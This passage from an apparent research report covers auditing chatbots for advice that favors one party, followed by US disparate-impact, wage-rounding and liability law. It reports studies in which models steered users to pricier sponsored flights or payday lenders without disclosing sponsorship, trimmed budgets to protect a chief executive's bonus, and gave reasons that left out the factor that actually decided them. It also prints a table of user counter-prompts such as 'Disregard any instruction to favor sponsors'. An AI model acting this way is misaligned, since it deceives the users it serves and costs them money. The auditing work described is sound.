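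If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, an auditor can test directly whether the sources it finds make its advice favor one party. The auditor gives it two summaries of the same rule, one labeled as coming from a landlords' association and the other from a tenants' union, and then swaps the labels. Any consistent change in the advice comes from the labels. To test the effect of emphasis, the auditor can then keep the labels fixed and swap what the two summaries emphasize.

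The effect of training text is harder to test because nobody outside the company can replace the text. If training text does tilt the errors, the tilt should be largest on topics where one party wrote most of the guidance. An auditor could take 20 topics, record who wrote the first 50 search results for each, and compare each party's share of the results with how often the chatbot's errors favor that party. A match would be weak evidence, since the topics also differ in difficulty.

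### General rules and local exceptions

Many legal protections are local additions to a weaker general rule. US federal law lets most landlords refuse housing vouchers, but New York City and some other places forbid it. The general rule probably appears far more often in a model's training data than any one city's exception. If the model gives the general rule everywhere, it will be wrong only where an exception exists, and every error will favor the landlord. MyCity's answers about vouchers fit this pattern.

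Comparing places with and without the exception can't by itself show whether a chatbot's errors come from ignorance of the exception or a lean toward landlords. Where landlords may refuse vouchers, a chatbot with either problem gives the right answer. The auditor also needs a case where the general rule protects tenants but some places have removed the protection. The table compares two hypothetical chatbots. Chatbot G has learned general rules well and local exceptions badly, and has no lean. Chatbot H has learned both equally well but leans toward landlords.

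| General rule favors | Local exception? | Who is right | Chatbot G's errors | Chatbot H's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | No | Landlord | 5% | 5% |
| Landlord | Yes | Tenant | 30% | 20% |
| Tenant | No | Tenant | 5% | 20% |
| Tenant | Yes | Landlord | 30% | 5% |

Over all four rows, Chatbot G errs on 17.5 percent of questions whichever party is right, while Chatbot H has a gap of 15 points. But an auditor who checked only the first two rows would find a gap of 25 points for Chatbot G and 15 for Chatbot H, and would wrongly conclude that Chatbot G favors landlords more than Chatbot H does.

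Chatbot G can still harm tenants more in practice if most local exceptions protect them. The bottom row may be hard to fill in some areas of law. States can require more overtime pay than US federal law does, but not less, so an auditor will find few local overtime rules that take away a worker's federal rights.

Stating the local rule in the prompt avoids this problem. Chatbot G should then err about 5 percent of the time in every row. If Chatbot H still gets 20 percent of the tenants' questions wrong, missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors. Stating the rule also lengthens the prompt, so the auditor should also try a true but irrelevant rule of the same length.

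### Instructions and money from the operator

The company that offers a chatbot writes its system prompt, and may earn more from some answers than from others. Most of the evidence on this cause comes from shopping. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model give priority to airlines that paid the site a commission. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

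Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it 64.1 percent of the time to users whose messages suggested they were well off, and 48.6 percent of the time to users who seemed poorer.

When the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average and left out the price 21 percent of the time.

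The experiment shows that an operator can tilt advice with a mild suggestion, and a user who never sees the system prompt would have no way of knowing. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the experiment only shows that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. The first objection is right in that the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude steers its ordinary users toward sponsors.

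#### The replication and its counter-prompts

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials for each. They also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence of no more than 30 tokens to the question. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

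| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

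In 465 of 1,000 paired trials, the open-weight models recommended a sponsored option only without the table request, and in 6 they did so only with it, so chance can't explain the difference. But the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table on these models, so the table itself may have contributed little. A trial that asked only for a table would show whether it helps by itself. A tenant with a legal question has no equivalent of "pick the cheapest", so the request may not work as well for her.

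On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 percent barely changed the rate of sponsored recommendations, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 percentage points. At least for this old model, the cause seems to be the instruction rather than the commission. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) even found that shopping agents penalized products labeled as sponsored on the product page, while they rewarded those that the platform endorsed.

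Maier and colleagues also repeated a test in which the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. This test is closer to a legal dispute because borrower and lender have opposing interests. But the system prompt told the models to promote the lenders, a stronger push than the suggestion about airlines.

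The flight percentages depend on which model grades the replies. For the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47 percent with GPT-4o as grader and 71 percent with GPT-4o mini. The drop after the table request was large with either grader.

#### Whom the chatbot works for

An operator can also influence advice through the questions a chatbot asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had GPT-6 Sol write one question for a simulated shopper choosing between two products. A separate recommender saw the answer but not the sponsor's name. Over 40 cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after a neutral question. The rate was also 40 percent when the system prompt mentioned that the platform would benefit. It rose to 70 percent only when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main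 strength and leave out its rival's. A legal chatbot could do the equivalent by asking a tenant whether she has paid late but not whether the landlord has made repairs. Each later answer might look correct given what she had told it.

Li's mild instruction had no effect, while Wu and colleagues' had a large one. This may be because Li's model is newer and less affected by such suggestions, or because Li's recommender never saw the instruction.

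Li also describes an experiment in which Wadi and Ma (2026) varied which party a shopping agent worked for. In its subtitle, their paper *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* attributes a bias toward sponsors to that role. In practice, the role often depends on who supplies the agent. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* compares a platform-provided agent to rented bowling shoes and warns that such an agent has strong incentives to put the platform first. A chatbot in a property manager's tenant portal is in a similar position.

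To test whether an operator's instructions make a chatbot's errors favor one party, an auditor can send the same questions to the deployed chatbot and to the underlying model without those instructions. If the errors favor one party only in the deployed chatbot, the operator's setup is responsible. The deployed chatbot may also use different documents or an older version of the model, so the auditor can better isolate the effect of the instructions if the operator lets them remove one instruction at a time.

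The version without instructions is needed because advice can cost people money even when nobody has sponsored it. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes an experiment in which people who relied on a chatbot for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

### A place in the organization

Companies also place AI systems in their hierarchy. A personnel chatbot might report to a manager whose bonus depends on keeping wages low. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether such a reporting line changes a model's advice even when nobody tells it to favor the manager.

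Researchers asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on a research program, a marketing campaign or a piece of equipment. They also gave every model a document showing that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. Forecast income was $40,000 above the target in half the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half. When it was below, cutting the research or the marketing would save the bonus, but cutting the equipment wouldn't, because a company doesn't deduct an equipment purchase from operating income all at once. The researchers used two sentences in the system prompt to tell the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All three versions included an instruction to be objective.

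The measure was the share of the research or marketing budget that the model recommended cutting. When the bonus was at risk, this share rose by 8.1 points for models reporting to the chief executive, 3.5 for those reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Some extra caution after a poor forecast may be reasonable, so So and Imas subtracted the auditor's figure:

loyalty effect = (rise when reporting to the chief executive) − (rise when reporting to the auditor) = 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points

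This result is fairly weak. Its *p* is 0.065 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double that. Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gives a difference of 4.2 points, with a one-sided *p* of 0.027. No role had a significant effect on the equipment decision, which couldn't affect the bonus.

A follow-up with four models is more convincing. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive. Concern for the company's income can't explain the difference, because the company's position was the same in both cases.

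Five of the eight models cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini didn't. This proportion is not an estimate for AI models in general, because So and Imas chose the models after pilot tests, partly to include some they expected to respond. The reporting line and the recipient of the advice also changed together in the main experiment, so part of the effect may be a tendency to please whoever will read the answer.

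The cause of this behavior is uncertain. The computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini suggests in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models copy the power dynamics in human conversations.

An auditor could adapt the design to overtime. The system prompt would tell a personnel chatbot that it reports to a manager whose bonus depends on labor costs, to a manager whose bonus depends on sales, or to an outside auditor. Workers would ask each version what the company owes them, and the correct answers would be the same in all three. If the chatbot understated overtime more often only when the manager's bonus depended on labor costs, the cause would be the reporting line and the bonus together. One sentence of instruction may then correct most of the understatement. When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence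 the recommendation, the response to a threatened bonus fell from 9.7 to 1.9 points. A general request to identify conflicts of interest helped less, and that improvement could be due to chance.

### AI products and the model's own developer

A model may overrate AI systems, which could bias its advice toward a party that relies on them. For example, if an employer fires a worker because of an AI performance score, a chatbot that overstates the accuracy of such scores will favor the employer.

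Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 100 requests for advice on investments, study, careers and startups. The models answered with lists of five recommendations, and about 75 percent of the lists included something related to AI, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so this result alone doesn't show a bias. The researchers therefore also asked the models for salary estimates, which they could check against US government records.

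In each of 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, one job had an AI-related title and the other didn't. Switching to the AI title while keeping the occupation, location, industry and other details the same raised the models' predicted salary by 10.2 percent. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more. The models therefore exaggerated a real difference, overstating the AI jobs' relative pay by about 7 percent (1.102 ÷ 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

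All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for other jobs. They also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates by about 28 percent more for AI programs than for similar computing programs. General enthusiasm for technology therefore can't fully explain the results.

A bias toward AI doesn't always favor the same party. A worker who relies on an inflated salary estimate errs in their own favor by asking for too much, but the performance score in the firing example helps the employer. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson) also found no consistent preference for algorithms over people across eight models. An auditor could test for the bias in the firing example by attributing the same score to an AI system in one prompt and to a supervisor in the other.

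There is some evidence that models favor their own developers. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which coding agents had to write software that calls a language model. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the prompt described the other company's product as better, Codex mostly switched, while Claude's choices hardly changed. The agents also tended to pick their own model as the judge when designing an evaluation.

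When each agent favors its own developer's product on the same task, a difference in quality can't explain the pattern, so it helps to test several developers' agents together. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. But the pattern could also arise because each agent has the most information about its own developer's software, or has instructions to use it.

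These tests concern software rather than disputes. In a consumer audit, auditors could ask each developer's model whether a company must refund an annual subscription after an outage, using prompts that differ only in whether they name OpenAI, Anthropic or an unrelated company. If each model were stricter with its own developer's customers and treated the other companies alike, familiarity with a software kit wouldn't explain the difference.

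### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

A feature of the prompt can affect a model's answer without appearing in the model's stated reasons. Asking the chatbot why it answered as it did, or reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, would be quicker but could miss such an effect.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one trait. They recorded an unmentioned bias if the trait changed a model's decisions and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where its decision flipped. They used McNemar's test to determine whether the trait changed decisions, correcting for the number of traits tested.

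Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, it rejected the first applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, saying good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks sensible by itself, and only comparing them shows that religion made the difference. A chatbot could likewise treat a driver's fixed schedule as proof of employment when the driver asks and as a minor detail when the company does.

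Most biases were 2 to 6 points. Every gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored the minority group. To check their method, the researchers planted biases in the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B and told it to keep half of them out of its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. However, a computer program wrote the paired applications, and some pairs may have differed in more than the intended trait.

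A model's mention of a factor in its reasoning doesn't prove that the factor affected its decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called those backgrounds irrelevant. A search of its reasoning for mentions of race would find many, including in cases where race had no effect.

So and Imas give an example in which a model's reasoning differs from its final advice. In its reasoning, the model calculated that ending the research program would secure the chief executive's bonus, then added that the bonus shouldn't be the main consideration. In its explanation to the chief executive, it recommended ending the program because the lead chemist had left and profit margins were under pressure, without mentioning the bonus. So and Imas caution that this doesn't prove concealment, since a short explanation has to leave things out. The reasoning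 is most useful to auditors when they are deciding what to change in the next test.

### Changing one input at a time

If an auditor changes one input, runs both versions many times and finds that the answers differ between them, the change caused the difference. This holds even if nobody knows how the model works. The auditor should run both versions over the same period, because a company can update a model without notice. An update may account for part of the improvement So and Imas found, because some of their comparisons were between trials run in April and trials run in July.

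The method can't show how training produced the response. A chatbot that discourages workers from suing may have learned to do so from employers' web pages, or its developer may have trained it to be cautious about lawsuits. The prompts would produce the same answers either way. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) calls for new methods to separate bias caused by training data from bias caused by guardrails, the restrictions that developers add. For some open-weight models, the developer also publishes a version saved before it trained the model to follow such restrictions, and an auditor can compare the two, but with most commercial chatbots only the company can do this.

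Causes can also overlap, so an auditor who changes only one input at a time can misjudge how much each cause matters. Suppose an employer runs Chatbot B with its own instructions, and errors against workers are 15 percentage points more common than errors against employers. The auditor tries neutral instructions, then a prompt that states the relevant rule, then both. The table shows the gap in each test.

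| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's instructions | 15 points | 4 points |
| Neutral instructions | 9 points | 2 points |

Stating the rule in the prompt removes 11 points of the 15-point gap, and replacing the employer's instructions with neutral ones removes 6, but making both changes removes 13 rather than the combined 17. The employer's instructions add 6 points when the chatbot has to recall the rule but only 2 when the prompt states it, so neither cause accounts for a fixed share of the gap. The remaining 2 points may be due to chance or to an input that the auditor hasn't thought to change.

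## When a measured disparity counts as unfair or unlawful

Even if an audit shows that a chatbot errs more often in employers' favor, and further tests show why, that doesn't settle whether the disparity is unfair or illegal. US courts have long had to decide when unequal outcomes in hiring, housing and lending are acceptable. The three steps they use in disparate impact cases are a good way to examine a chatbot, even where the law doesn't apply to it.

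### The three steps

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger 2026, Courthouse News) outlines how disparate impact claims have worked in employment cases. Workers first show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The workers can still win if they show that there is a less discriminatory alternative.

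Suppose a property company runs a chatbot for its tenants. On questions where the tenant is right, the chatbot answers in the company's favor 8 percent of the time in English and 20 percent in Spanish. Most tenants who write in Spanish are Hispanic, and the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, covers national origin.

At the first step, the tenants must show more than the 12-point difference. The Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), but it required a robust causal link between a particular policy and the disparity. Blaming the chatbot as a whole might be too vague. If the company loaded its tenancy guides only in English, and the difference nearly disappears when a tester adds Spanish versions, the tenants can point to the missing guides. They would also have to show that the wrong answers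 caused people to lose something, such as a deposit.

The second step is harder to satisfy for an advice tool than for a hiring test. If a typing test fails more members of one group, an employer can defend it by showing that the job involves typing. A wrong answer about a deposit has no value as advice, so the company has to defend whatever causes the errors. It could argue that translating every guide costs too much, but it could hardly argue that the errors save it money on deposits.

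At the third step, the tenants might propose that a model translate the guides and a bilingual lawyer check the most important pages. This alternative must also meet the company's need. Until July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied a similar test to lenders. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the old wording. A business need justified a practice only if the lender couldn't reasonably meet it "as well by means that are less disparate in their impact".

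### Testing the alternatives

An auditor can look for an alternative by experiment. Suppose an employer's personnel chatbot has the same error rates as Chatbot B, 20 percent on worker-right questions and 5 percent on employer-right ones. The auditor gives five versions of it the same 300 questions of each kind. Before the test, the auditor and the employer agree that an acceptable alternative must be at least as accurate overall, add no more than one percentage point to either error rate, and cost no more than twice as much to run. The table shows hypothetical results.

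| Version | Errors on worker-right questions | Errors on employer-right questions | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 87.5% |
| Told to treat both parties fairly | 18% | 6% | 12 points | 88% |
| Told to side with the worker when in doubt | 11% | 11% | 0 points | 89% |
| Given the wage statute and official guidance | 8% | 5% | 3 points | 93.5% |
| Larger model at four times the cost | 7% | 6% | 1 point | 93.5% |

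The instruction to side with the worker does best on the gap alone, but it mostly moves the chatbot's criterion, so employers get more than twice as many wrong answers as before. Adding the statute and guidance helps workers without hurting employers, because it supplies knowledge the chatbot lacked. The larger model does about as well but fails the cost condition.

The best of several versions usually looks better than it is, since part of its lead is luck. The added guidance may also cover the rules in these 300 questions especially well. The auditor therefore tests the current version and the chosen one on new questions that nobody used to compare versions, say 500 of each kind. The current version might now err on 19 percent of one kind and 5 percent of the other, and the new version on 10 and 6 percent. The gap falls from 14 points to 4, a slightly smaller improvement than in the first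 test, and accuracy rises from 88 to 92 percent. The 10-point reduction in the gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Real searches can end in disagreement about how much accuracy a fairer version may lose. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the lending model of Upstart, an online lender, and when the process ended in 2024 the two had not agreed on whether a less discriminatory version was good enough to adopt. An outsider, such as a worker suing her employer, usually can't change the chatbot's sources or instructions, so she would need a court to order access before running this experiment.

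### When one error costs more than the other

An operator might instead defend the gap itself by arguing that one kind of error does more harm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* accepts that some asymmetry is justified. Criminal courts, at least in theory, would rather let ten guilty people go free than punish one innocent person. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't, so an imperfect system should lean toward granting them.

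The same reasoning can support tilting legal advice toward one party. Suppose a worker loses $5,000 when a chatbot wrongly tells her she has no claim, and her employer loses $500 in time spent answering the claim when it wrongly tells her she has one. If Chatbot A advises 100 workers with a valid claim and 100 without one, and gets 10 percent of each group wrong, its errors cost workers $50,000 and employers $5,000.

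If Chatbot A kept the same ability but moved its criterion to wherever the total loss is smallest, it would make about 1.5 errors against workers and 35 against employers. Workers' losses would fall to about $7,500, employers' would rise to about $17,500, and the total would drop from $55,000 to about $25,000. A chatbot with a strong directional bias can therefore do less harm overall than an even-handed one. (With these costs, a lean toward employers would do more.)

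This argument is weaker for advice than for trials, because a jury has to convict or acquit, while a chatbot can say that the claim is uncertain and give the filing deadline. That answer protects the worker without misinforming anyone. The result also depends on the assumed costs. If a bad claim cost the employer $5,000 as well, the best criterion would be neutral. The employers who pay the extra $12,500 also never agreed to this tradeoff.

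The opacity paper mostly examines who makes such choices and why. An agency may prefer wrongly refusing benefits to wrongly paying them, because supervisors notice improper payments more. A company may prefer whichever error leads to fewer complaints or saves it from providing a service. These motives can produce the same error rates as concern for the public, so outsiders may not be able to infer the motive from the rates.

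The paper argues that decision-makers should ordinarily have to justify an asymmetry and disclose enough for the public or an oversight body to judge the justification. They would first disclose error rates, which reveal no trade secrets and don't help anyone cheat the system. A suspicious pattern would then lead to demands for further disclosure. The paper proposes the same approach for "systematic directional biases" in generative AI. An operator whose chatbot favors workers in its answers about deadlines would have to state that policy, the costs it assumed and the resulting error rates.

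This seems right, with two qualifications. According to the paper, random errors should be symmetric, but a chatbot can also make more errors against one party because that party's questions are harder. An asymmetry is a reason to ask for an explanation, which may be innocent. The paper also treats asymmetries in highly accurate systems as relatively unimportant. That may be reasonable for an agency with a few thousand cases, but even a small gap affects many people when a million workers consult a chatbot.

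### Whom discrimination law protects

Discrimination law doesn't cover most of the biases that an audit like this might find. The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which applies to lending, covers several of the same traits, plus age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. Neither law covers status as a tenant, landlord, worker or employer, so a chatbot that misleads all tenants equally doesn't violate these laws merely by favoring landlords, however large the gap.

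Discrimination law can apply when errors that favor one party also burden a protected group. Suppose a city has 10,000 Black renters and 30,000 white renters, and 1,000 of each hold housing vouchers. A chatbot wrongly advises landlords that they may refuse vouchers, as MyCity's did, and landlords who follow the advice turn away a tenth of voucher holders in each group. They have then turned away 1 percent of the city's Black renters but only 0.33 percent of its white renters. A wrong answer about deposits might affect both groups at the same rate. An auditor needs to know who depends on each rule to distinguish these cases, because error rates alone don't show it.

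In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers challenged a software company's scores, which landlords in Massachusetts used to screen applicants. A federal judge allowed their Fair Housing Act claim to proceed in 2023, and the company settled for about $2.3 million the next year. But SafeRent's scores fed directly into decisions about particular applicants, while a general chatbot that explains the law to anyone who asks is further removed. A court could well hold that the Act doesn't cover the chatbot.

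### The federal rollback

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact liability since April 2025, when an executive order from President Trump made it US policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds that December, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), from the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

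The CFPB's new lending rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate impact claims. A lender can still violate the rule by designing or applying a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected trait with the intent to help or hurt a group.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority, relied on a defective cost-benefit analysis and failed to answer many public comments. It didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

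In housing, HUD (2026) proposed on January 14 to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts. This was only a proposal, although the title of Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) suggests that the change had already happened. NCLC still described it as a proposal in mid-2026, and HUD doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since.

None of these changes repeals a statute. *Inclusive Communities* still binds lower courts, so tenants and mortgage applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act whatever HUD does. A borrower bringing such a claim under federal law over a car loan or credit card would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute. Courts have been free to do that since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies on what an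 ambiguous law means.

State law may offer another route. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, 14 state attorneys general told companies in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact law remains enforceable and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress.

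### Arguments for and against the rollback

Supporters of the rollback argue that the law should guarantee equal treatment, not equal results. According to the executive order, disparate-impact law creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) justified dropping disparate-impact cases by arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported.

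New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results for that reason was itself illegal discrimination.

Critics reply that the law prohibits only unjustified disparities, and that looking at effects can expose intentional discrimination that people have learned to hide. The second and third steps and the outcome of *Inclusive Communities* are hard to reconcile with the claim that statistics alone decide these cases. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the plaintiff lost because it hadn't shown that a specific policy caused the disparity.

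In lending, the two sides disagree about whether the text of the credit law covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and this interpretation fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which describes a consequence. The credit law has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait.

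NCLC answers that Congress modeled the credit law on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that for 50 years regulators and courts had read the law to cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does, so the CFPB can argue its position more freely than an agency could in housing.

HUD makes the more modest argument that courts no longer defer to its regulations and that case law has changed since it wrote them. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that repealing them may still limit one of the few remaining ways for people at risk of housing instability to address structural barriers to affordable homes.

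The Justice Department's legal office has proposed keeping disparate impact in employment but narrowing it. Under the office's June 2026 opinion, according to Knappenberger, aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related, and workers would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" would be illegal. A chatbot that misinforms one group because its sources are out of date would almost never be illegal under that standard, since nobody intended the errors.

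### Rules that ask whether errors even out

Some rules outside discrimination law depend on whether errors favor one of two opposed parties. Many US employers round workers' clock times, for example to the nearest quarter of an hour. A federal regulation, 29 CFR 785.48(b), accepts this on the presumption that the rounding "averages out", provided that workers aren't underpaid over time.

Rounding clock-in times to the nearest quarter-hour can favor the employer, even though it rounds in both directions. A worker who clocks in at 8:07 gets paid from 8:00, and one who clocks in at 8:08 gets paid from 8:15. If the employer punishes lateness, most people will arrive early. A worker who clocks in at 7:55 every day loses five minutes each time, or almost 21 hours over 250 working days. In *Houston v. Saint Luke's Health System* (2023), a federal appeals court let workers pursue a claim after an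 analysis found that nearly two-thirds of them had lost time, and that they had lost more than their colleagues gained.

A California appeals court adopted the federal standard in *See's Candy Shops v. Superior Court* (2012). It held that the company's policy of rounding work time to the nearest tenth of an hour is lawful if it is neutral on its face and in its effect over time. *AHMC Healthcare v. Superior Court* (2018) upheld rounding at two hospitals where the workforce as a whole had gained, even though slightly more than half the workers at one of them had lost. By that standard, a chatbot could pass if gains and losses cancel out across tenants as a group, even if many individual tenants lose.

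More recent rulings have limited the idea that errors can cancel out. In *Donohue v. AMN Services* (2021), the California Supreme Court prohibited rounding for meal breaks. A worker who took lunch from 11:02 to 11:25 had a 23-minute break, but the company's system recorded 11:00 to 11:30, the full half-hour that the law requires. A longer lunch on another day doesn't make up for the missing seven minutes. Errors about legal deadlines don't cancel out either. If a chatbot gives one tenant a deadline that is ten days too late, giving another tenant one that is ten days too early doesn't help the first.

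*Camp v. Home Depot* (2022) went further. Home Depot recorded its workers' time to the minute but then rounded it, and one worker lost 470 minutes of pay over several years as a result. The appeals court held that an employer that knows the exact time has to pay for it, even if its rounding is neutral. The California Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to review the decision. The appeals court's reasoning resembles the third step of a disparate impact case, because the company already had a more accurate method. Likewise, if an operator can easily give a chatbot the correct rule, the claim that its errors even out is a poor excuse for not doing so.

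Checkout inspections measure both how often prices are wrong and whether the errors favor the store or the customer. In a model procedure that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for US states, an inspector scans a sample of items and compares each price with the one on the shelf. Usually, 98 percent must match. The inspector also counts overcharges and undercharges separately, because ordinary carelessness should produce both. For example, a store that forgets to enter a sale price overcharges customers, and a store that forgets to remove one after the sale undercharges them. When the FTC and state inspectors checked about 17,000 items in 1996, 2.2 percent scanned too high and 2.6 percent too low.

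A single inspection provides little evidence of whether errors favor the store. A store can pass with two errors in 100 items, and if errors are equally likely either way, both will be overcharges a quarter of the time. If ten such visits produce 20 errors and 17 are overcharges, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce 17 or more overcharges in only about one of every 780 sets of 20 errors. A rule for advice tools could copy this design by setting a minimum accuracy and, over a larger number of questions, a maximum gap between the errors favoring each party.

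### Liability for wrong advice

Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's advice may be able to recover it without proving that the advice was biased. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal awarded a customer a refund for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its chatbot gave him inaccurate information because the airline didn't take reasonable care, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

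US courts often apply a narrower rule for negligent misstatement, which covers information that a business supplies to guide others in their business transactions. A shop owner who asks about overtime fits that description better than a tenant who asks about an eviction. A prominent warning to consult a lawyer also makes it harder to argue that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. If a landlord locks out a tenant because of a chatbot's bad advice, the tenant can sue the landlord but would have trouble suing the chatbot's operator, which never advised her.

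These claims deal with one answer at a time, so they are poorly suited to a bias that makes many people each lose a little. An audit could still help someone who sues. If it had shown the operator that its chatbot got 20 percent of workers' valid claims wrong, and the operator had changed nothing, the operator would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Consumer protection law can address a pattern of errors because it covers what a company tells the public about its product. The FTC accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in 2025, the company paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence. A company that advertised impartial advice about tenancies, while its own tests showed that the advice favored landlords, would risk a similar case.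 The FTC's retreat from disparate impact shouldn't prevent such a case, since a claim can be deceptive whether or not it harms a protected group.

### Loyalty to the user

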